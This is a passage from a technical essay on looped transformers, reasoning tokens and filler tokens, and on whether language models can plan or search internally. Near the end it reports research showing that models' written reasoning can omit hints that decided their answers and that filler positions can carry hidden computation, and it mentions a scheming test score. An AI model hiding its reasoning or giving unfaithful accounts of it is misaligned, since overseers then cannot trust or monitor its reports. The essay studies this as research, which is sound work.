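$N_{\text{once}}$ is the number of parameters in the opening and closing layers, $N_{\text{rec}}$ is the number in the repeated block, and $r$ is how many times the block runs. The sum in brackets is the effective parameter count, the size of an ordinary model that would reach the same loss on the same amount of text. If $\varphi$ were 1, running a block four times would be as good as having four separate blocks, while at 0 the repeats would add nothing. The best fit was 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53. Four iterations therefore make a block equivalent to $4^{0.46} \approx 1.9$ separate blocks, and eight make it equivalent to 2.6.

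Suppose that an ordinary 20-layer model has a billion parameters. A looped model of the same width, with a four-layer block that runs four times, has only eight separate layers. That gives it 40% of the parameters, or about 410 million including the connection that feeds in $e$. Its effective size, as a share of the ordinary model's, is

$$\frac{4 + 1.89 \times 4}{20} \approx 0.58,$$

so it should reach the same loss as an ordinary model with 580 million parameters. But each token still passes through 20 layers, so the looped model costs as much to train as the one with a billion.

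The disadvantage persisted at a larger scale. Schwethelm and colleagues trained another pair of models with about 20 times the compute of their largest earlier runs. The model with four iterations had a loss 0.061 higher than the ordinary one, within the range of 0.05 to 0.08 found in the smaller experiments.

The exponent depends on the training method and the model's design. To save compute, developers often trace the error back through only the last few iterations, a method called truncated backpropagation. Huginn's training traced it back through the last eight. When Schwethelm and colleagues went back through only the last half of the iterations, they saved about 30% of the training compute per token and used it to train on more text. The loss fell, but the exponent also fell, to 0.38. The extra text and a shift towards wider models improved the results, but each iteration became less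 useful, probably because the early iterations received too little training signal.

Hyperconnections raised the exponent to 0.65. They pass two versions of the state from one iteration to the next, instead of the standard one, and mix them using learned weights. By the calculation above, the 410-million-parameter model would be worth about 690 million ordinary parameters, compared with 540 million under truncated backpropagation. The hyperconnections figure may be too high, because the team did not give the ordinary models the same improvement.

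### A ceiling on the gain

With any exponent above zero, enough iterations could in principle replace any number of parameters. The law that Chen and colleagues fitted to looped mixture-of-experts models in September 2026 rules this out. For a dense model, it is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N + \kappa_1 N_{\text{rec}}\left(1 - e^{-(r-1)/\kappa_2}\right).$$

The term in large brackets is 0 for a single pass and approaches 1 as $r$ grows, so looping adds at most $\kappa_1 N_{\text{rec}}$ effective parameters. $\kappa_2$ sets how quickly the gain approaches that limit. In the final fit, $\kappa_1$ is 0.37 and $\kappa_2$ is 1.40 for dense models, so about half of the possible gain comes from the second pass.

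Adding experts raises both constants. The router can send a token to different experts on each pass, so later passes can use parameters that earlier ones did not. In models with eight times the usual number of experts, the router sent a token to about 1.7 times as many different experts over eight passes as it did in one.

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Truncate or Not?*, also found a ceiling, using nearly 600 training runs of dense models with up to 16 iterations. The fitted formulas can be used to compare the three laws by how many separate copies of the block a given number of passes is worth:

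| Fitted law | 2 passes | 4 passes | 8 passes | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwethelm and colleagues, dense | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.6 | None |
| Xiong and colleagues, dense | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chen and colleagues, dense | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Chen and colleagues, eight times the experts | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The gain from extra passes seems to have a ceiling. Chen and colleagues fitted scaling laws to dense models with up to eight passes and used them to predict the loss at 16. The law with a ceiling had a typical error of 0.009, compared with 0.031 for a power law like the one Schwethelm and colleagues use. They accept that their formula is an approximation that holds only before the gain levels off.

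The laws disagree much more about the size of the gain, so there is no single rate for converting iterations into parameters, even for text loss. Part of the reason may be that Schwethelm and colleagues shortened the block as they added passes, to keep the depth constant, while the other two teams kept the block the same and let the depth grow. The three teams' data and training methods also differed.

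All three laws do agree that separate layers help more than repeated ones for the same computation. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a developer who can choose the model's size and wants the lowest loss for a given training budget should not loop at all. The penalty for two passes is small, however. A model that ran its block twice used 8% more compute than the best ordinary model, but it achieved a slightly lower loss with 27% fewer parameters outside the vocabulary.

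If a device's memory fixes the model's size, looping becomes more attractive as the training budget grows. But Xiong and colleagues estimate that the best number of passes grows only as about the 0.24 power of training compute, so ten times as much compute would justify about 1.7 times as many passes. Most of the remaining compute should go toward training on more text.

### Knowledge and reasoning respond differently

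These exchange rates may understate how much iterations help with planning, because text loss measures planning poorly. Looped models tend to compare better on reasoning than on loss or recall.

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) tested this with tasks that need many steps but almost no stored knowledge. In one, a network had to add as many as 32 three-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. A single layer run once got almost every sum wrong. The same layer run 12 times added 32 numbers correctly 99.6% of the time, compared with 100% for a network with 12 separate layers.

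Another task is closer to following arrows on a graph. The network reads a sequence of letters, finds an earlier occurrence of the last letter, moves to the letter that followed it there, and repeats from that letter. With 32 hops, a single layer scored 49.0% after one pass and 99.5% after six passes, while six separate layers scored 99.6%. Six layers cannot complete 32 hops at one hop per layer, so the networks presumably learned to combine hops, much as the doubling method combines paths.

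On artificial school mathematics problems, one layer scored 24.5% after one pass and 73.2% after eight passes. Eight separate layers also scored 73.2%. On these tasks, repeating a layer helped nearly as much as adding a separate one, whereas all the laws give repetition a much smaller relative benefit for text loss. None of the tasks requires choosing between actions, so they do not test search.

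Saunshi and colleagues then trained language models with up to about a billion parameters on 250 billion tokens. The looped models had a higher loss and memorised less than ordinary models that used the same amount of computation. On reasoning tasks, they came much closer to the ordinary models and sometimes did better. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the effective depth, so each doubling of the number of passes brought a similar gain. The gain was larger for tasks that needed more reasoning.

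Chen and colleagues found a similar split in a larger experiment. They trained a looped mixture-of-experts model with 1.3 billion parameters and an ordinary one with 2.9 billion, using the same training compute for both, and then varied the number of passes in the looped model:

| Model | Passes | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Mixed reasoning (BBH) | Trivia (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 2.9 billion | 1 | 42.9% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
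| Looped, 1.3 billion | 1 | 10.5% | 18.6% | 18.2% |
| Looped, 1.3 billion | 2 | 30.0% | 26.7% | 24.1% |
| Looped, 1.3 billion | 3 | 41.0% | 30.1% | 25.6% |
| Looped, 1.3 billion | 4 | 41.5% | 31.5% | 27.1% |
| Looped, 1.3 billion | 5 | 41.2% | 31.8% | 27.0% |

With three or more passes, the smaller model roughly matched the larger one on reasoning but remained far behind on trivia. The scores hardly improved beyond three passes. The smaller model also needed more computation to answer than the larger, ordinary model, about 1.5 times as much at four passes.

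*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) presents Ouro, a family of looped models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters that run their layers four times. It reports that they match ordinary models with up to 12 billion parameters on a wide range of tests. Based on controlled experiments, it attributes this to better use of stored knowledge, since looping did not let the models store more.

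Later training widened Ouro's lead on hard mathematics. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) used reinforcement learning that rewarded the model's internal states across the iterations. The 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro then solved 26.7% of the problems in AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, while Qwen3-4B, an ordinary four-billion-parameter model, solved 3.33% after its own reinforcement learning. The competition has only 30 problems, so Ouro solved eight and Qwen3-4B solved one. The two models also learned from different data, and Ouro used more computation per token, so looping may not explain the whole gap.

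The evidence from matched models is less clear. Schwethelm and colleagues refitted their law to the loss on answers to particular kinds of question. The exponent was 0.58 for factual knowledge and 0.71 for reading comprehension, both better than the 0.46 for text in general. The results for mathematics and simple reasoning were too noisy to fit. In their large pair of models, the looped one was behind by 0.081 on knowledge and 0.028 on mathematics, and ahead by 0.005 on simple reasoning. This fits the general pattern, but each model was trained only once.

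### Where added iterations stop helping

A looped model may have time for many more steps than it uses. Jin, Deng and Wang (2026) tested this in *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, using short programs such as "A = pear, B = A, C = B, print C". To find the answer, a model must follow C to B, B to A, and A to "pear". They mixed two or three such chains in each program and measured the longest chain a model could follow with at least 80% accuracy.

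Thirteen ordinary language models could follow chains of only 1.4 to 3.6 lines, and the looped models did no better. With three chains, the smaller Ouro model reached 1.6 lines after two passes, 2.3 after three and 2.2 after four or five. Huginn reached 1.4 to 1.6 lines whether it ran for 8, 16 or 32 iterations, although the extra iterations added almost 100 layers of computation.

Jin and colleagues then added 32,769 trainable parameters to the smaller Ouro model at a single layer and left its original parameters unchanged. They trained the new parameters on chains of up to 40 lines. With two chains in each program, the model could follow 60 lines after four passes, about 146 after six, and at least 160 after eight.

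The team traced the improvement to how the model passes information between lines. At each line, the model can use attention to copy information from the line it refers to, and so identify which chain it belongs to. In the original Ouro, this copying never reliably reached the fifth line. In the altered model, it continued through the middle layers on every pass, reaching line 4 after the first pass and lines 9, 25 and 40 after the next three. When the team blocked attention to the line directly above in the chain, the copying stopped.

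Most of what the model needed to follow long chains was therefore already in its original parameters. Even when the addition acted only on the first pass, the unaltered later passes extended the model's reach to about 25 lines. A network may use only a small part of its available depth unless its training favors using more.

Networks trained directly on chains of reasoning make better use of their iterations. *SanSi* (2026) describes a looped model trained on puzzles that needed up to eight dependent steps. On puzzles about objects changing places, it reliably handled two steps after one pass and nine after eight. An ordinary model with three times as many parameters handled three steps. On puzzles about chains of liars that needed 9 to 16 steps, more than any in training, the looped model scored 49.9% after one pass, no better than guessing, and 72.6% after eight. Running it for more than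 the eight passes used in training did not help.

Other projects have met the same limit. Schwethelm and colleagues note that the benefit of extra passes in one looped model levelled off near the average number used in training, and that Ouro showed no gains beyond its trained depth. Jin and colleagues' altered models kept improving for longer, but they too got worse when run far beyond their training range. *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026) suggests that extra passes refine a single learned function, so they stop helping once the network computes that function accurately. It also found that looping helped much less in networks where each position can draw only on earlier positions, as in most language models, though the cause is unexplained.

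In one design, a third pass greatly reduced accuracy. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoopCoder-v2*, trained separate seven-billion-parameter models to run one, two, three or four passes. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the one-pass model solved 43.0% of the problems, the two-pass model 64.4% and the three-pass model 27.6%. To save time, their design processes passes for neighbouring tokens in parallel, so on later passes each position receives the previous position's state instead of its own. Yang and colleagues think this mismatch does about the same harm on every pass, while the benefit of each additional pass shrinks. Ordinary looped transformers do not have this mismatch, so a third pass need not reduce their accuracy.

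Better scores also don't show what happens during the iterations. Geiping and colleagues hoped that repeated processing would let a model explore several directions at once, which would be close to internal search. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) looked for step-by-step reasoning inside Huginn by converting its intermediate states into words while the model did arithmetic. It found little sign of orderly intermediate steps, and Huginn did much better on school mathematics when it wrote out its reasoning. Hidden reasoning is still possible, because intermediate results might take a form that these methods cannot convert into words.

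### Planning in a network that plays Sokoban

The clearest evidence that repeated steps can support planning comes from a much smaller network trained on a single game, Sokoban. The player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. Boxes cannot be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible to solve. A good player therefore works out the consequences of a push before making it.

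Guez and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks to play by trial and error, without a search program or a separate model of the rules. The most studied version has three layers and runs them three times before each move. It also keeps its internal state between moves, so it can continue developing a plan while it plays. Huginn, by contrast, starts its repeated block from fresh random numbers for each token, although it can attend to its results for earlier tokens.

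Guez and colleagues argued that the network plans, and part of their evidence was that extra computation helps it. According to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), showing the network the opening position ten times before letting it move raised the proportion of levels it solved by 4.7%. The repeated views contained no new information and the parameters stayed the same, so the gain must have come from the extra steps. This alone does not prove that the network plans, because slow pattern recognition could also benefit from more time.

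Later work by Bush and colleagues (2025) found representations of plans inside the network. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024) reports that the network's internal state contains a map of where it will push the boxes, and that this map helps cause its later moves. The network refines its plan over time. Without extra steps, it sometimes makes a greedy move before it has settled on a plan that solves the whole level. It has learned to gain time by pacing, or walking around without making progress.

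*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* explains part of how the network builds these plans. Some groups of the network's internal numbers, which the paper calls path channels, form maps of the board. Each channel stands for a direction, and a high value on a square means the network tends to move in that direction from there. Learned connections between neighbouring squares extend these paths step by step, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and weaken it, so that another path can replace it.

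This comes close to the definition of internal search in the first section, because the network represents possible paths and abandons those that lead nowhere. The network's design makes the task easier, since its internal numbers form a grid like the board and each step passes information between nearby squares. A language model would have to learn a suitable arrangement. But the Sokoban network has only about 1.3 million parameters, roughly 2,700 times fewer than Huginn, so even a small network can form a plan and revise it internally.

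## Reasoning tokens: more steps through written text

A looped transformer gets extra steps by running its internal state through the same layers again, whereas most language models get them by writing text that later forward passes can build on.

### Back to the first layer

Because information only moves up through the layers, a 62-layer network that works out in layer 60 that W is a dead end has two layers left to use that result. But if the network writes "W is a dead end", those words enter the next passes at the first layer, and all 62 layers can work on them. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. A 62-layer network that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore run about 62,000 layers in sequence without extra parameters.

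A written token carries much less information than a looped transformer passes from one loop to the next. A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 holds at most 17 bits. A looped transformer passes on a list of numbers for every position, and a list of 1,024 numbers with 16 bits each holds up to 16,384 bits. A model that reasons in text has to reduce its intermediate results to one token at a time before its lower layers can use them again.

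### What T written steps can compute

Li and colleagues proved how much writing can add. In their notation,

$$\mathsf{SIZE}[T(n)] \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}[T(n), \log n, 1].$$

The left side is the set of problems that circuits with roughly $T(n)$ gates can solve on inputs of length $n$. The right side is the set of problems that a transformer can solve after writing roughly $T(n)$ tokens, if it has a fixed number of layers, a width that grows as the logarithm of $n$, and a fixed number of bits for each internal number. Such a transformer can therefore compute any circuit of size $T$ in roughly $T$ written steps, however deep the circuit is.

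The proof uses one token per gate. For example, a circuit might flip its first input and then check whether the result and the second input are both 1. For the inputs 0 and 1, the model writes "1" for the first gate and "1" for the second. At each position, a built-in code specifies which kind of gate comes next and where in the text that gate's inputs are. Attention fetches those values, the small network that follows computes the gate, and the model writes the result. Each pass computes at most one gate, so a circuit with thousands of gates in a row needs no more layers than a circuit with two.

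The codes in this construction contain the whole circuit diagram, so they grow with the number of gates, and each input length needs its own set. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, avoid this with a different proof. They show that one fixed transformer can imitate $t$ steps of a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, by writing $t$ tokens. The proof idealises attention and slightly changes how the network rescales its numbers. What the transformer gains depends on how the number of tokens grows with the input:

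| Tokens written for an input of length $n$ | What they make possible |
|---|---|
| About $\log n$ | Little, and not deciding whether a path joins two vertices of a directed graph |
| About $n$ | Keeping track of a changing state, such as the result of a series of shuffles |
| About $n^2$ | Deciding whether a path joins two vertices |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Every problem in P, and no others |

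The limits in the first row depend on standard conjectures in complexity theory. The last row includes the planning problems involving chance that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can always solve in one pass, if those conjectures hold. Such a transformer could solve them by writing for long enough, but Merrill and Sabharwal think so many passes through a large model would probably be impractical.

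About $\log n$ extra layers are enough to solve the path problem, but $\log n$ tokens add little because there are few enough possible texts to check all at once. Suppose the input has 1,024 symbols and the model writes ten tokens, each a 0 or a 1. It could write only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ texts. A wide, shallow network could check them all in parallel, find the one the model would have written, and take the answer from it, without waiting for the ten tokens. With 1,000 tokens there are $2^{1000}$ possible texts, far too many to check. Li and colleagues use this argument to prove that, under their limits on numerical precision, a logarithmic number of tokens leaves a transformer within TC⁰.

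Li and colleagues also trained transformers to combine a series of shuffles of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly around 20%, no better than guessing. To test whether written steps help only by giving the network more to learn from, they trained other networks to predict the same intermediate results without being able to read them back as text. Those networks did better than ones trained on final answers alone, but worse than the ones that wrote out the steps. On a repeated squaring task, a network with a single layer could succeed by writing out its steps.

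These experiments gave the networks a correct method to imitate and tested whether they could predict each token of a correct solution from the tokens before it. The networks therefore never had to find a method or recover from a mistake.

### Tokens compared with loops

Whether it is better to write or to loop depends on the problem's structure. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna, 2025) studies questions that branch into smaller questions, such as the value of (6 + 2) × (4 − 5). A deep transformer can answer all the subquestions at one level of the tree at once, so it needs about as many layers as the tree has levels. A shallow transformer can write out its steps instead, using about as many tokens as the tree has parts. A balanced tree with 1,000 parts would take about ten layers or 1,000 tokens. The shallow network can stay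 small as the problem grows, but it cannot do the work in parallel.

Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, extend this to networks that repeat their computation internally. The number of iterations a looped transformer needs is proportional to the depth of the computation, while the number of tokens a model needs when it writes out its steps is proportional to the computation's size. They prove that looped transformers can solve more problems in the same small number of steps. Their proof groups the tokens into blocks of $\log n$ tokens, where $n$ is the input length, and a parallel network can compute each block in one round. For an input of about 1,000 symbols, each block has about ten tokens, so 100 tokens amount to about ten rounds of parallel work.

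Their experiments trained networks on four problems that suit parallel computation:

| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops | 16 tokens | 32 tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining a series of 64 operations | 0.8% | 100% | 0.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Whether a path joins two of 32 vertices | 95.8% | 99.0% | 81.4% | 88.2% | 100% |
| Evaluating an arithmetic expression | 99.4% | 99.7% | 47.6% | 48.2% | 82.5% |
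| Fewest edits from one string to another | 72.9% | 90.7% | 80.9% | 87.5% | 94.8% |

The path problem is the closest to search, and eight loops did almost as well on it as 64 tokens. But running a loop takes more computation than writing a token, because a loop updates every position in the input. Eight loops over 64 positions make 512 updates, whereas reading 64 tokens and writing 32 more takes 96. Xu and Sato count steps because they care about waiting time, and they argue that modern hardware can run a loop about as quickly as it writes a token.

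Writing has an advantage over looping on problems where randomness helps. The program usually picks each token at random according to the network's probabilities, so a model can write out many random samples and use them to estimate, for example, the number of ways to colour a map. Xu and Sato prove that loops without randomness cannot solve some problems of this kind, assuming that fast randomised methods can approximate some counts that no fast deterministic method can. The proof does not directly cover Huginn, the looped model from the previous section, because Huginn's internal state starts from random numbers.

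### One long chain, many short ones or a row of dots

The number of tokens a model uses can be a misleading measure of how far it can follow a line of reasoning. Suppose that a model with 62 layers has 6,400 tokens to spend on a problem:

| Use of 6,400 tokens | Longest chain of layers |
|---|---|
| One chain of reasoning | About 397,000 |
| 64 separate attempts of 100 tokens each | About 6,200 |
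| 6,400 meaningless dots before the answer | 62 |

All three involve a similar number of forward passes. Only the first allows a result found early on to influence thousands of later steps.

Separate attempts help when the model sometimes succeeds and something can recognise the success. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being right, 64 independent attempts have a 96% chance of including at least one right answer, since $1 - 0.95^{64} \approx 0.96$. A program that can check answers will find a right one if it is there. A majority vote may not, because one wrong answer could appear more often than the right one. More attempts will hardly help if the problem needs a longer chain than any attempt allows. On the example graph, one attempt could follow A and another W, and a checker could choose the one that reaches G. The program that runs and compares the attempts would then be doing part of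 the search.

When tokens are limited, a long chain of reasoning can also make results worse. Ma, He and colleagues (2025) prompted a reasoning model to skip its usual deliberation and go straight to the solution. With the number of tokens held equal, the model did better this way on seven sets of problems in mathematics, theorem proving and programming. With 700 tokens, it scored 51.3 on one set of competition problems without the deliberation and 28.9 with it. The deliberation probably often used up the 700 tokens before reaching an answer.

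Researchers use dots and other filler tokens to test whether extra tokens help even when they carry no information. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained four-layer transformers to decide whether a list contains three items whose digits sum to a multiple of 10 in every position. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three items do, since 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10. On lists of 12 items, networks that had a row of dots before the answer reached 100% accuracy. Networks that had to answer immediately reached 66%, close to chance, despite five times as many training steps.

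The dots give the network more positions at which to compute. At one layer, each dot's position can hold the sum of a different pair of items. At the next layer, the network can check each position for a third item that brings the sum to zero. It processes all the pairs in parallel, so the dots add width but no serial depth. Merrill and Sabharwal's doubling method for graphs uses blank tokens in the same way. A transformer with any reasonable number of filler tokens remains within TC⁰.

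Whether the networks learned this method depended on their training examples. When Pfau and colleagues trained them only on examples with dots, accuracy on lists of 14 items stayed at about 71%, the same as without dots. The networks learned to use the dots when half of the examples instead had the sums for all the pairs written out. They did not learn to use the dots from examples of ordinary step-by-step reasoning, in which later steps depended on earlier ones.

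The 2023 commercial models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler tokens on common benchmarks. Later models gained a lot without any special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested open models on short systems of equations, such as "If $a = 51$ and $b = 2a - 21$, what is $3b - 79$?" Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. On one task, dots, numbers and letters in order all worked about equally well, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question did not help. This is expected if filler provides space for computation, because those positions cannot use a question that comes after them.

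The equations form a chain of dependent steps (51, 102, 81, 243, 164), so the large benefit from extra width is surprising. Brauer and colleagues converted the internal numbers at the filler positions into tokens to see where each value appeared. The values appeared in the same order through the layers as when the model answered immediately, but across more positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The chain was short enough to fit into one pass, and filler probably made the chain more reliable without lengthening it.

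### What longer reasoning has bought

In the board game Hex, extra search during play can replace some training. Charlie Snell and colleagues reported a similar exchange for language models in 2024. With extra computation at test time, a model could outperform one 14 times larger on problems the smaller model could already sometimes solve. A month later OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of reasoning. According to *Towards Reasoning Era* (2025), these chains differ from the shorter ones models wrote before because they reason more deeply, explore more widely and go back over earlier steps. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that several measures of AI ability began to rise faster around the time reasoning models appeared. The evidence comes mainly from programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically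 and so train models more easily.

The gains are less regular elsewhere. Dao, Ganai and colleagues (2026), in *DIRECT*, tested models that break an instruction such as "sort these books" into steps for a robot. They compared versions that reasoned at length with versions that reasoned little or not at all, and recorded the average score out of 100 and the time each took to plan:

| Planner | Little or no reasoning | Long reasoning |
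|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 31.6 (1.9 seconds) | 48.3 (120.8 seconds) |
| GLM-4.6 | 27.2 (2.1 seconds) | 46.1 (24.1 seconds) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61.2 (1.9 seconds) | 64.2 (15.9 seconds) |
| Gemini-ER 1.6 | 62.9 (2.3 seconds) | 62.6 (7.0 seconds) |

Reasoning helped the weaker planners most. Even for Qwen3-VL, the version without reasoning did as well or better on 44% of tasks, while taking less than 2% as long. The two versions of that model had different training, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference in score.

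Dao and colleagues then trained a small network to decide, task by task, whether the planner should reason. With Gemini 3 Flash this scored 64.8, slightly more than reasoning every time, and took about half as long. With Gemini-ER it scored 63.9, more than always reasoning or never reasoning, so long reasoning must have lowered the score on some tasks. The team also compared planners with 2 billion to 235 billion parameters. Scores did not rise steadily with size, but parameters and reasoning tokens improved different parts of planning. Larger models could use a wider range of the robot's skills, while reasoning helped most when a task had unstated physical or spatial constraints.

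Longer chains of reasoning leave more room for error. *LongCoT* is a benchmark of 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Each step is easy for a leading model, but a solution takes tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. At release, GPT 5.2 solved 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro 6.1%. Accumulated errors could explain much of this failure. If a solution has 3,000 steps and each is right 99.9% of the time, all of them will be right only 5% of the time, unless the model notices and fixes its mistakes. The companies have since replaced both models with stronger ones, so the scores are out of date.

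On other problems, the number of possibilities is a bigger obstacle than the length of the solution. *CubeBench* (Gao, Zhang et al., 2025) tested language models on scrambled Rubik's cubes. Given the colours as text, GPT-5 solved 75% of the cubes that needed one to four moves. No model solved any that needed eight or more. With 12 possible turns at each move, there are about 21,000 sequences of four moves and 430 million of eight. Writing out a search through the longer sequences would take billions of tokens, so a model needs a better method, such as solving the cube in stages. The models did much better when given a program that finds solutions. *CubeBench* did not vary the amount of reasoning, so its results do not show how much extra tokens would have helped.

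Models now complete far longer tasks than these results from 2025 might suggest. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the 50% time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in the time a human expert would take, that a model is expected to complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. This trend does not isolate the effect of test-time compute, because newer models are also better trained and can run programs and see the results as they work. Measuring what tokens contribute would require keeping the model and its tools the same and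 varying only how much it writes.

### Pencil and paper

Someone who multiplies two four-digit numbers on paper works out each small product mentally and writes down the results. Similarly, when a model searches the example graph in writing, the network chooses each vertex and recognises dead ends, while the text records where it has been. The alternatives and their outcomes are on the page, so this is not internal search.

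Reasoning tokens correspond more closely to thinking time than to brain size. The same network can write ten tokens for one question and 10,000 for the next, just as a chess player can use the same brain to play blitz or to spend ten minutes on a move.

Writing reasoning tokens is more like working with pen and paper than like thinking for longer, because whatever a model writes remains available to its later passes. A person who thinks for an hour without paper has to keep every intermediate result in mind. Merrill and Sabharwal describe the number of written steps as a resource "akin to time or space", where space means memory, and prove that the memory a model can use grows with the number of tokens it writes.

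But the text doesn't record all of the model's computation. A model's later passes can attend to the internal numbers at earlier positions as well as the words there, and the filler experiments show that models use these numbers. Brauer and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3 to add a number to a fact, such as Mozart's age at death, with 100 dots before the answer. They then replaced the internal numbers at the dots with those from a question about a different fact. In 13% of cases the model gave the answer for the other fact, although the visible text had not changed. A model that searches in writing might likewise do part of the search internally, where a reader would not see it.

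The written reasoning may also leave out what decided the answer. Brauer and colleagues cite tests in which models used a hint in the prompt but often did not mention it, in some settings more than 80% of the time. A model could choose A internally and only then write a comparison of A and W. One could test whether the written search matters by changing its result, for example to "A leads nowhere", and checking whether the model switches to W.

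A model and its text can arguably also be treated as one system. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of a person's mind, using the example of Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who looks up addresses in his notebook as other people recall them from memory. A language model depends on its text at least as much as Otto depends on his notebook, because a standard transformer has no other way to return a result from its top layers to its bottom ones. If the question is whether an AI system can compare plans and act on the best one, it matters little which part of the comparison is written out.

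The argument is persuasive about what the system can do, but it does not make tokens a measure of the network's size, just as Otto's notebook does not enlarge his brain. Someone can also read a notebook or take it away, and researchers can separately test what abilities remain without it.

Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured time horizons for models that had to answer without writing any reasoning (*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). These horizons doubled roughly once a year, much more slowly than METR's. The kinds of task differ, but the comparison suggests that written reasoning, tools and the training to use them account for much of the recent progress on long tasks.

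The unaided horizon may have risen sharply since. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts it at roughly 15 to 40 minutes for Astra, compared with three minutes for GPT-5.5. Astra is the OpenAI model that reportedly runs some of its layers more than once. The estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks. It therefore adds ten imaginary benchmarks of much longer tasks and assumes that Astra would fail them all. Without these, the calculation for short answers gives 2.5 hours.

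Astra could follow ten lookups in a row without an error and solved 78% of a set of chess puzzles, compared with 34% for GPT-5.5. But it solved only 31% of sudokus and 15% of KenKen puzzles (grids filled in using arithmetic clues), both of which people usually solve with a pencil. Filler tokens raised Astra's score on competition mathematics from 77% to about 89%, but lowered its score on a numerical test of strategic scheming, where ten tokens were enough for a 14-point drop.

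## Being able to run a search and learning to run one

The number of parameters, layers, loops or written tokens limits which computations a network can perform, but training determines which of them it learns and may leave much of that capacity unused.

A network's design allows many functions $f_\theta$, one for each setting $\theta$ of its parameters. The network is able to search if at least one setting would make it do so, but it learns to search only if training, which starts from random values, arrives at such a setting. The theorems about depth in earlier sections concern only whether such a setting exists.

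Training can miss parameter settings that run a search, because each small change to the parameters has to reduce the error on the training examples. If a partial search gives no better answers than guessing, nothing in training pushes the network towards a complete one. Researchers study this problem on graphs, where a program can generate unlimited examples of known difficulty.

### Same network, different training graphs

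*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* tested whether small transformers could learn the task from the first section, naming the next vertex on a path to a goal. The networks had six layers with one attention head each. Unlike in most language models, each position could draw on later positions as well as earlier ones. Each network trained on 883 million graphs with up to 41 vertices, which a program generated continually so that the network could not succeed by memorising them.

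Saparov and colleagues trained one network on random graphs, made by ordering the vertices and drawing arrows at random from earlier ones to later ones. Most of these graphs have a look-ahead of one or two, and a look-ahead above six is extremely rare. The researchers trained another network on star graphs, in which several chains of equal length lead away from the start and the goal is at the end of one of them.

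For a third network, the team designed "balanced" graphs, in which every look-ahead was equally common and there were as few shortcuts as possible. A network could use a shortcut if, for example, the start were always the only vertex with no arrow leading into it. The program added a chain of vertices leading into the start, and other vertices with random connections, to prevent this.

The network trained on random graphs did badly at larger look-aheads, even ones that had occasionally come up in training. The network trained on star graphs did reasonably well on balanced graphs but less well on random ones. The network trained on balanced graphs was almost perfect on all three types. All three networks had the same design and the same number of training examples, so the differences in performance came from the choice of examples.

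The team also trained a network on balanced graphs with look-aheads of up to 12. It could handle look-aheads of 13 and 14, but nothing larger.

### Merging the sets of reachable vertices

To find out how the networks solved the task, Saparov and colleagues changed individual attention weights and recorded which changes affected the answer. They then altered the input to see what information each important attention step relied on. They used these results to reconstruct the network's calculation on 2,000 new graphs.

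The networks had learned to store, at each vertex's position, a set of other vertices reachable from it. Each layer merges overlapping sets. On the example graph, if A's set includes B and B's set includes C, a merge adds C to A's set. The sets can double in size at every layer, much as in Merrill and Sabharwal's doubling method, but here the networks learned the method in training. The reconstruction showed this pattern in almost all examples for the trained networks, but not for an untrained one.

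Many merges were smaller than they could have been. Four doublings are enough for 16 steps, so a six-layer network trained on look-aheads of up to 12 has more layers than it needs and can succeed without merging as much as possible at each one. Saparov and colleagues think this is why the network failed on look-aheads beyond 14.

A network is searching internally if it picks A because G is in A's set but not in W's. The reconstruction is only partial evidence that the networks do this. It checked for an unbroken series of merges along the correct path, so it does not establish that the networks used what they had computed about the wrong branches.

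### Larger graphs and wider networks

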